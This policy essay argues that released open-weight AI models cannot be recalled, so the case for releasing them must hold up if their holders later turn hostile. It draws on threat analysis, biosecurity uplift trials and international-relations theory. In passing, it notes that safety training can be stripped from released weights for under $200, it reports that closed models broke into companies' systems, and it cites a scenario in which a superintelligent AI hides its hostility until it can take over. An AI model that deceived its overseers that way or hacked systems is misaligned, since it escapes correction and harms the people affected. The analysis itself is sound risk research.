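# Changing adversary intent and the permanence of released AI model weights

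## Released weights, threats and intent

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Nobody can recall the copies, but the aims of the people and governments holding them can change. A revolution can put a laboratory under new control, for example, and a skilled chemist can join a violent movement. A developer who publishes weights because the actors able to misuse them are currently friendly is therefore justifying a permanent release by intentions that may not last. People in the wider debate over open and closed AI disagree about how reasonable this is, and their dispute draws on intelligence analysis and the study of political violence as much as on computer science.

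The parameters, usually called weights, are numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. For practical purposes they are the model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion of them. The download is 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026), about two bytes per parameter, and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running such a model at a useful speed takes far more expensive equipment. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists computing costs and expertise among the practical barriers that can remain after a release.

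The alternative is closed access, in which the provider keeps the weights on machines it controls and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The provider can monitor requests, suspend an account, or quickly change the model for everyone. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control. Restrictions on who may use an open model are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its LLaMA 1 release in March 2023. Monitoring is also harder, and how much harder depends on where the model runs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company specialising in hosting models knows which ones it hosts, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. The developer can't monitor a model that runs on a user's own computer.

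Developers who release weights also lose control over the model's safeguards. They train chat models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without losing performance. Safeguards on closed models can fail too, since users find prompts that get round the refusals and some providers let customers fine-tune. But a provider can screen the requests and training data that pass through its systems, and NTIA judged that these defences do not work reliably once the weights are released. People can also modify released models for harmless purposes. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes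 how the startup CTGT retrained Chinese models to answer questions their developers had taught them to avoid.

### A withdrawal that failed

Recalling a model means ending everyone's ability to use it. A closed-access provider can do this by switching off a server. In April 2024, Microsoft inadvertently showed what happens when a developer tries to recall open weights.

A Microsoft Research Asia team in Beijing published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on GitHub and Hugging Face. The largest had 141 billion parameters and was a modified version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The model card dates the release to 15 April, while the first news report put it a day later. Within hours, Microsoft had removed the model from both sites. Company policy required an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve any release, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft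 Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which carries an extract from The Information's story. In a 16 April apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing and was hurrying to complete it.

By then, several people had downloaded the model, and they put it back on the same two sites, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. The removal seems to have made matters worse. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, from OctoAI, a hosting company that continued to offer the model, describes a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed that a withdrawn model must be toxic, and many new mirrors on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* is the page for one such copy, where a third party reposted the weights with the original model card and its Apache 2.0 licence,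 which permits redistribution. The page has recorded 9,808 downloads in one month.

Commercial hosting also lasted a long time. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a listing on a marketplace that passes users' requests to hosting companies, shows no provider since 18 November 2026. This implies that customers could still rent the model about 31 months after Microsoft withdrew it. The listing gives no reason why hosting ended, but anyone with a copy of the weights can still run the model.

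WizardLM-2 was probably not dangerous. OctoAI commissioned a toxicity test from the evaluation firm Vijil, and the model scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was built on. OctoAI was selling access to the model and had an interest in a good result, but nobody seems to have produced a bad one. The case is therefore evidence only about permanence. A large company with strong reasons to want its model back acted within hours and could not retrieve it.

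Taking a model off the main sites is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It does little against a motivated user, who needs only one surviving copy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that theft can turn closed weights into open ones, although they knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

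### Threat as capability times intent

Whether a permanent copy is a threat depends on who has it. Intelligence agencies have a long-standing way of thinking about this, and the American political scientist J. David Singer gave it its best-known form in a 1958 paper, *Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability is what an actor can do with its skills, money, equipment and tools. Intent is whether it wants to cause a given harm and would act on that wish. Vandepeer (2011) shows in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on the formula and its influence, that Singer formalized an existing practice. American and British intelligence analysts were already sorting the Soviet threat under these two headings in papers from the late 1940s, and a 1936 American manual used the same distinction for the battlefield. Few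 analysts have put numbers into the formula.

It still matters that capability and intent are multiplied rather than added. Adding them would make a heavily armed friend a considerable threat, whereas multiplying them makes the threat zero because the friend has no hostile intent. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence whom Vandepeer quotes, wrote in 1998 that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero."

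If threat is capability multiplied by intent, an actor with a capability of 10 and an intent of 0, on an arbitrary scale, poses a threat of 0. A newly released tool that doubles the actor's capability to 20 leaves the threat at 0. If the actor's intent later rises to 0.1, the threat rises to 2, even though the actor has acquired nothing new at that point. Without the tool, the threat would have risen only to 1. The release therefore accounts for half of the new threat, although it seemed harmless at the time because the actor's intent was 0.

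Both factors in Singer's formula are estimates, and putting intent at zero is a strong claim because it cancels any amount of capability. A small mistake about the intent of a very capable actor can therefore hide a large threat. Vandepeer objects instead that the model was developed around states, which are few and clearly defined, and is too simple for the shifting groups and individuals behind attacks like the London bombings of 2005, where four British citizens used home-made explosives. In such cases an analyst may not know that there is an actor to assess. This is a serious objection to using the formula for warning, but a weaker one to its logic. The argument about open weights needs only that logic, which is that severe deliberate harm requires someone with both the capability and the intent, or people working together who have both between them.

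### What a release adds

A fair assessment of a release includes only the capability it adds. If a textbook, a search engine or an older model would have served an attacker equally well, publishing another model changes little. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues define it similarly, as the risk a release adds over "existing models or other technologies."

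To estimate the marginal risk of open models, Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, including the likely malicious actors and their resources; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the existing defences; looks for evidence of added risk; considers how easily defenders could respond; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own trial runs in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, where open models could already be tuned to a particular victim and run on a laptop.

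The estimated risk of releasing a model's weights depends on the baseline. Compared with the tools already in circulation, a release may add very little risk. Kapoor and colleagues also allow a comparison with releasing the same model through an interface, where the difference is largely that the provider can monitor use and cut off access. Those powers matter little until a capable user stops being harmless, so an analyst who compares open with closed release and considers only present users will undervalue what the provider gave up. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound, because each new model may be accepted as only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk grows.

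Intent enters the six-step framework at the start, when the analyst names the malicious actors. The last step is the natural place to ask whether that list will change. Kapoor and colleagues' examples for that step are the future course of the technology, how quickly attackers adapt to it, and new defences. They do not mention a change in who the attackers are, though the step does not exclude it. They say the framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not provide a way to weigh risks against benefits, and it leaves out risks that nobody has yet thought of.

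In Singer's terms, the threat a release adds at any moment is the extra capability it gives an actor beyond available substitutes, multiplied by the actor's intent. Both can change after publication. The extra capability shrinks as substitutes become available. Intent can rise or fall, and no property of the model determines which.

### Two ways for capability and intent to meet

Most writing about the misuse of open models concerns people who are already hostile gaining new capabilities. For example, a group that has long wanted to cause mass casualties but lacked the knowledge might gain some of it by downloading a model. NTIA's discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fits this pattern, since it covers the risk of lower barriers for non-experts. Uplift studies fit it too. In these experiments, some participants attempt a task with an AI model and others with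 a baseline such as the internet. The experimenter sets the task, so willingness is assumed and only ability varies.

Capability and hostile intent can also come together when people who are already capable become hostile. For example, a friendly government with good laboratories might download a publicly released model, and six years later a coup might replace that government. The new rulers would inherit the laboratories, staff and model files, but want to use them differently. This second route, the subject here, requires no further release, theft or lapse by the developer. Testing the model before release could not have detected it, because the change is in the intent of the people who hold the model.

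On this route, a capable actor is any state, group or person able to cause severe harm, either already or with the released model's help. An actor that could do its worst without the model gains little from it, so if that actor turned hostile, the release would bear little responsibility for the disaster. The release matters more when it gives a still harmless actor the ability to cause severe harm, or makes an actor's attacks faster, cheaper or harder to stop. An intent shift, meaning any change in an actor's intent after release, can also reduce the threat, for example when a hostile government falls.

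### The benign-intent argument

One argument for tolerating a release of model weights is that the actors able to misuse them do not want to. NTIA used part of this reasoning when it listed "the incentives for engagement in these activities" among the factors that determine whether open models create a substantive weapons threat. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Causing severe harm with the model takes skill, money or equipment that only a limited set of actors has.
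2. None of those actors now wants to cause such harm and would act on the wish.
3. **Their intent will stay as it is today for as long as the weights last.** (Permanence puts this premise in doubt.)
4. Where intent is absent, added capability adds no threat.
5. A release that adds no threat of severe harm, and brings benefits, is tolerable.
6. Therefore the release is tolerable.

Premise 4 is the zero case in Singer's formula. Premise 1 is a technical claim that an evaluation can test, at least for the models and attackers that exist at the time. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about the present, and the next section discusses the real evidence for it. Someone who finds "none" too strong can put "very few" in premise 2 and "very little" in premises 4 and 5 without changing the argument's structure.

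Premise 3 is easy to leave unstated, perhaps because it matters little for closed access. A closed provider can reassess its customers, so its judgement that they are harmless only has to hold until the next review. It can then close the account of any customer it misjudged, although that does not undo what the customer has already learned or made. Released weights cannot be recalled, so the judgement made on the day of release has to hold for every capable actor for as long as copies exist, including future governments and people who are now at school.

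The argument does not strictly require today's intent to last as long as the weights exist. Old weights may exist long after they stop being useful to an attacker, and intent matters only while the release still adds something. A defender of the argument can therefore weaken premise 3 so that today's intent need only outlast the model's marginal risk. This change is sensible, but it replaces a claim about character with a claim about whether the released model will stop mattering before capable actors turn hostile. An assessment of present intent does not measure how quickly either will happen.

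## The case for judging a release by who means harm today

Defenders of the benign-intent argument can point out that people capable of terrible harm rarely cause it. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedical science, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from the AI news site Transformer, gives both figures and quotes David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, as saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism." If many thousands of people have had dangerous skills for decades and almost none has used them to kill, the public is probably safe in large part because they don't want to, so a model that makes the same people somewhat more skilled should change little.

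The defender can add that governments are able to investigate present intent. People who plan attacks recruit, buy materials and talk, and hostile states make threats. No agency can investigate the intentions of a regime that does not exist yet or of a student who may join a violent movement in ten years. Anyone who wants to block a release can imagine such a regime or student, so worries about distant intent could justify banning almost anything. Universities teach virology to people who might one day become extremists, and cannot take the knowledge back. Armies train officers from allied countries that might later have a coup. Societies accept these irreversible transfers because the recipients seem harmless now, and the defender asks why weights should meet a stricter standard.

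Part of the answer is that a university selects its students, so someone has assessed them, however briefly. A developer who publishes weights doesn't choose who uses them, so the judgement that capable actors are harmless has to cover people and organisations that no one has assessed.

Publishing a model's weights also removes one way of assessing adversaries. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-affiliated hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running released weights on their own hardware. OpenAI sells closed access and so had an interest in making this point, but the point is hard to dispute. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of NTIA's 2024 report, quotes the comment but draws a different lesson from the episode, which is that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones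 are available.

The small number of biological attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems that few people intend harm. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to tell whether people were held back by missing knowledge or something else. If it was mainly missing knowledge, a model that supplies it would remove a protection that the release's defender attributes to good intentions.

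### Why skill and malice seldom meet

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei argues that individuals and small groups will rarely cause mass destruction while few of them have the ability. This explanation supports the benign-intent argument for the past but undermines it for the future. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells closed access to its Claude models and so competes with open ones. He draws on *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy observed that building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not need rare materials or large facilities. He feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals." Amodei finds Joy too pessimistic and rejects his proposal to give up whole fields of technology, but keeps his underlying reasoning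 about who has the ability to cause mass destruction.

Amodei adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, discipline and a lot to lose. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. Amodei argues that the fairly high education of many terrorists need not count against the correlation, because if a successful attack takes great skill, those who succeed will be skilled whatever the relation between skill and motive in the wider population.

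He worries that AI will break this link. A model that coaches an average person through a long, difficult process could give a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a virologist without the years of training that tend to filter such people out.

The claim that capable actors are harmless can go from true to false without anyone's intent changing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30,000 people can make a certain weapon and one in a million of them wants to. The expected number of dangerous people is 0.03. If a model then extends the ability to ten million people, of whom one in 100,000 wants to use it, the expected number rises to 100. Amodei's warning is therefore first an objection to premise 1 of the benign-intent argument, that only a limited set of actors is capable, and premise 2 fails as a result.

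Amodei also raises what he calls the best objection to his own view, which is that even violent people may not want to use biology. They might infect themselves, they could not easily choose their victims, and few of them have the patience for months of work. This is the benign-intent argument applied to one method of killing. Amodei considers it flimsy protection because the motives of disturbed loners "can change for any reason or no reason." He points out that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common as serial killing declined, with no new technology to explain the change. Violent people seem to copy each other. If he is right, the present preference for guns over biological weapons may be partly a fashion, and even an accurate account of it would be little help in predicting the next decade.

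He expects the risk of an attack to add up over millions of people and a few years, though he would bet against one happening as soon as it becomes feasible. Released weights would be in circulation that whole time. His first remedy is also harder to apply to released weights. Anthropic trains its models to refuse and runs a separate classifier that blocks answers related to biological weapons, which accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. People who run a downloaded model themselves can leave such a classifier out.

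### How much models help a novice

The largest laboratory trial of whether AI lifts unskilled people to a dangerous level found no clear effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in that biologists commonly use to carry genes into cells. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

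The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

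In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or doubled the success rate. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling, though the two groups may not have been measuring the same thing.

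The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also provided the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to join the tasks into a single process, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. But the participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, and a determined person might learn to get more out of it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

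The trial also tested mid-2025 models, and later work suggests that the models caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial with colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They read the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 had seemed to choose the right pieces of DNA. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). Many participants therefore went wrong in a step that needs only a computer, often with bad advice from the model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

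Studies of work done on a computer find larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and saw novices succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This last finding is the closest to the question, but it shows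 only that novices can succeed, which is weaker evidence than a measured advantage over a control group.

Nobody seems to have repeated the randomized trial with 2026 models. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a recent test of how much laboratory work OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can do unaided, but the laboratory was simulated and no novices took part. Scientists at SecureBio have argued that inexperience was never much of a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) write that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial remains good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform novices' abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that people can download now.

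Open models may be nearly as capable as closed ones. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test from September 2026 in which a biology researcher and an expert colleague put one harmless technical question to several models. The colleague gave 85% to the best answers from two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question isn't enough to rank the models, but the test illustrates that refusals by closed models don't keep this sort of help from anyone who can run an open one.

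Novices are also the wrong people to study if the concern is that people who already have skills will come to intend harm. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI, than about beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the benefit of AI may depend on what a user already knows. It cites CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene edits.

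One forecasting result supports this case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to consider a future repeat of the trial in which AI multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecasters evidently expect risk to rise much less than skill, and one plausible reason is that few people want to cause an outbreak.

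### Waiting for the first small attack

Scott Alexander makes a different case for leaving open weights alone for now, one that does not depend on everyone staying harmless. His essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* appeared on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in August 2026, a month after many large technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Alexander describes himself as neutral. He thinks that open weights probably can't last, but that people who worry about them should not campaign for a ban yet.

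He argues that the public resents paying to prepare for a disaster and overreacts once one has begun, as he thinks it did with 9/11 and COVID. Acting early therefore loses so much public support that campaigners should save it for dangers that would be too late to stop after the first small disaster. He counts a takeover by a superintelligent AI as one of these, because the AI would hide its hostility until it was ready to win.

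Alexander puts crime in another category. If criminals use open models to hack people, he thinks the damage may run to billions of dollars, and that governments will ban the models long before the internet collapses. He finds bioterrorism scarier but expects it to start small too. The median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a campaign of anthrax letters that would have killed one person might kill two. Alexander expects those two deaths to be enough for the government to "go into panic mode and ban everything." On this view, campaigners can state their prediction honestly, do nothing more, and save their political capital for problems that come without such a warning.

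He also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give defenders time to prepare. This is roughly right, but the lead may be shrinking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can learn from closed models what open models will soon be able to do, but not who will want to use them for harm.

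Alexander himself raises the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short period when AI makes attacks only a little worse. As a rough calculation, if attempts occur at random at a rate of λ a year and the period lasts T years, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is e^(−λT). Even if two dozen biological attacks had all taken place in the past fifty years, λ would be only about 0.5. The chance of no warning would then be about 61% for a one-year period and 37% for a two-year period.

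Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. If AI raised the rate to two attempts a year, the chance of a year without any would fall to about 14%. However, an attempt works as a warning only if investigators realise that AI helped. They may not if the attacker ran the model on a private computer, because no provider would have a record of the conversation. The reply about hacking is better, since attacks on computers happen every day, but it assumes that governments will respond by restricting open models, which the US government has not done so far.

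### The government's version

NTIA had recommended a similar approach in 2024. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three options: restricting the most capable open models, monitoring them and building the capacity to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. NTIA chose the second. It advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time" and to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, while keeping the option to restrict certain classes of weights later. Alexander favors waiting because of the political downsides, but NTIA did so because it judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

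NTIA did consider hostile states, but it sorted countries largely by their present alignment. It warned that "countries of concern" could use American weights for military and intelligence work, though it said the marginal risk for military research was unknown. It also hoped that releases would strengthen ties with partners, and it named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that support open models. A government that later changed sides would keep the models it had downloaded.

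The advice not to restrict open models has outlasted the administration that commissioned it. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind NTIA's review, and in June 2026 he signed an order giving the government access to certain models up to 30 days before their release. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the resulting plan would exempt open models.

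Citing American media, China's state news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026; "White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") that developers would voluntarily submit only closed models with the most advanced cyber abilities. An open model might face review later if its capabilities jumped. The plan came after OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Those models were closed, so this is an imperfect test of Alexander's prediction, but the alarm about AI hacking led to tests for closed models and an exemption for open ones.

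Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found that open-weight AI was also missing from the White House's list of 15 critical technologies. In October the government still had not published its testing framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear what the framework covered. The monitoring that NTIA wanted is therefore hard to find in public information. The only reported trigger for reviewing an open model is a jump in its capability, not a change in who might misuse it.

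### What a later ban leaves in circulation

Suppose a government bans open releases the day after an attack. The ban prevents new releases but cannot recall the models already out. Waiting to impose the ban was therefore safe only if the harm that the people whose intent prompted it could do with those models is tolerable.

In Alexander's scenario, the first alarming attack comes while AI makes attackers only twice as effective, and an immediate ban would hold open models near that level. In practice the level would be higher, because developers can publish more models while a government debates. An American ban would also not bind Chinese developers, who Alexander says make the best open models. Weights already released can also become more useful as people build better software around them, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not cover models with such software. Export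 controls have limits too. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they work only at the right chokepoints.

A more basic problem is that Alexander's scenario assumes a steady supply of people trying to do harm, so that small improvements in capability produce small increases in damage that the public sees. But capability can also grow while nobody who has it intends harm. Suppose, on the arbitrary scale used earlier, that the capability added by open models rises from 2 to 100 over five years while one actor's intent stays at 0. The threat is 0 throughout, and a monitor who counts attacks will find none. If the actor's intent then rises to 0.1, the threat jumps to 10. The same change in intent in the first year would have produced a threat of 0.2. The first attack can be large because nobody had a reason to stop the releases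 in the earlier years.

The amount of warning depends on who turns hostile. A violent movement may grow in public, and its less competent members may fail before its more competent ones succeed, which fits Alexander's expectations. A trained person acting alone may give much less warning. Amodei points out that such people tend to be hard to catch because they are intelligent and capable.

Governments are a harder case for this approach. A war or a coup often follows months of visible tension, but tension between states is not the kind of small AI-assisted attack that Alexander expects to set off a ban. If it did set one off, the government that everyone feared would already have the files. Alexander's case for waiting discusses only criminals and terrorists. He uses Japan before Pearl Harbor, an enemy that hid its plans until it could strike, to explain why people cannot wait for a hostile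 AI to reveal itself, and the same reasoning applies to a hostile state. A defender could answer that a state at war would have better models of its own by then. That may be true, but the safety of the release would then depend on those other models rather than on anyone's present intentions.

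## The case for judging a release against future intent

People can misuse copies of released weights for as long as the model would still help them. The argument from future intent is that a developer should therefore count the harm it expects over that whole period, including harm from people who become hostile only after the release.

Judging a release of weights against future intent means replacing a single judgement about each capable actor, such as "friendly", with an intent distribution, which gives the probability of each intent the actor might hold over a stated period. A government that is almost certain to be friendly next month may still have a one in ten chance of turning hostile within five years. The release has to be tolerable given that chance, and it has to compare well with closed access, which the provider can end.

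A defender of the benign-intent argument can answer that a stable ally's friendliness today is good evidence that it will stay friendly over the next decade. International relations scholars have argued over a version of this claim for decades.

### Whether present intentions predict future ones

In *The Gathering Storm*, a lecture on China's rise, Mearsheimer (2010) argues that foreign observers can see and count a state's weapons, but its intentions are in the minds of a few decision makers, who may lie about them. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union wanted to dominate Eurasia. Even if someone could establish what China's leaders want today, Mearsheimer argues, nobody can say who will run any country's foreign policy in five or ten years, "much less whether they will have aggressive intentions."

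Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, added that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on that article, he treats future intentions as harder to judge than present ones. New leaders may take office, or current leaders may change their minds. Shifts in power, new technology and diplomatic realignments can also lead governments to revise their plans. In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, he rejects the claim that a state's current intentions are evidence of its future ones.

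Rosato also tested his view on the historical cases that seem to count most against it, such as the rapprochement between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the end of the Cold War. He concluded that the governments involved stayed acutely uncertain about each other even then. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, a broadly favourable review, asks how a state can have intentions at all when intentions belong to individual minds. The criticism is fair, but it offers little reassurance to anyone relying on a friendly government, because if a state's intent is only its leader's intent, an election or a coup can suddenly replace it.

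Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd disagree with Rosato, and they and colleagues debated him directly in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). In GW Research (2011), a university magazine, Glaser accepts that a state is usually uncertain about another's motives but argues that it still knows something about them and doesn't view all states alike. The United States worries far more about the prospect of a nuclear Iran than about Britain's existing nuclear arsenal, and Glaser thinks it has good reason to.

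Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, described how a state can prove that it is trustworthy by taking a risk that a hostile state would not take. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the mechanism with a two-round game. Each player is either benign, and prefers cooperating to exploiting a partner, or hostile, and prefers exploiting. Neither knows which the other is. Both kinds of player lose equally if a partner exploits them, but only hostile players gain by exploiting, so benign players are always more willing to risk cooperation. If the first round matters too little, hostile players cooperate in it to win trust and then exploit their partners in the second. If it matters too much, benign players are afraid to cooperate. In between, only benign players cooperate, so cooperating proves that a player is benign. With Yoder and Haynes's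 illustrative payoffs and a 20% chance that the other player is benign, this works when the first round's stakes are between 40% and about 67% of the second's.

Yoder and Haynes then had people play the game in a laboratory. Players recognised benign partners best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. Even the best signals left players quite unsure of each other, and pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, contrary to Kydd's theory.

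The main difficulty with applying Kydd's model of reassurance to a release of weights is that its players stay benign or hostile for both rounds. A costly signal shows whether a partner is benign now, which is informative about the future only if partners rarely change. Glaser's point is more useful here because it concerns differences between states. A stable democracy that has been an ally for a century is surely less likely to turn hostile in the next five years than a dictatorship with a disputed succession. That is a reason to give the democracy a low shift rate, which is the yearly rate at which a capable actor that is not hostile becomes hostile, but not a rate of zero. Glaser allowed for change in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003). He called the West's relations with Russia promising but wrote that renewed competition with a reinvigorated Russia "two decades down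 the road" was easy to imagine, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine 19 years later.

The sceptics' view is also an awkward basis for the argument from future intent. If future intentions are as radically uncertain as Mearsheimer says, nobody can assign the probabilities that an intent distribution needs, and the alternative is to plan for the worst. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, reasons this way when he argues that a state that might one day face a powerful and reckless opponent should try to become the strongest power and treat preventive war against a rising rival as a serious option. A developer that reasoned like this would never publish anything. The argument from future intent works better with the more modest premise that present intent is useful evidence that becomes less reliable over time. At a shift rate of 2% a year, an actor known to be benign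 today has a 98% chance of still being benign in a year, 90% in five years and 67% in twenty.

Mearsheimer also argued that China's restraint in 2010 was little evidence of how it would act later, because its military was too weak to do much else. Restraint is weak evidence of good intentions in anyone who lacks the means to do harm, and releasing a model's weights may give them the means. Intent may also change as capability grows. Some of the scholars whose letters to the journal International Security appear in ChinaMed (2026) argue that Beijing's tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities, even if its goals have not changed. If they are right, having a powerful model could make some people more willing to use force.

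### The value of being able to change course

An irreversible choice has a disadvantage even before anything goes wrong, because it prevents the chooser from using what they learn later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this idea in their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered a natural area that a society could either develop or preserve. The society can preserve the area now and develop it later, but not the reverse. If it expects to learn more about the land's value, it should subtract something from the expected benefit of developing now, to account for the choice it gives up. This amount is now known as option value, or more strictly quasi-option value. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, also from 1974, the French economist Claude Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its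 average will choose irreversible options too often. Neither result depends on an aversion to risk.

In this example with invented numbers, a published model brings a benefit of 6 in each of two periods while a certain capable actor stays friendly. There is a 25% chance that the actor turns hostile in the second period, and the model would then cause a net loss of 40. The developer has three plans.

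- Publishing now is worth 6 + (0.75 × 6) − (0.25 × 40) = 0.5.
- Never publishing is worth 0.
- Waiting for one period, and publishing only if the actor is still friendly, is worth 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

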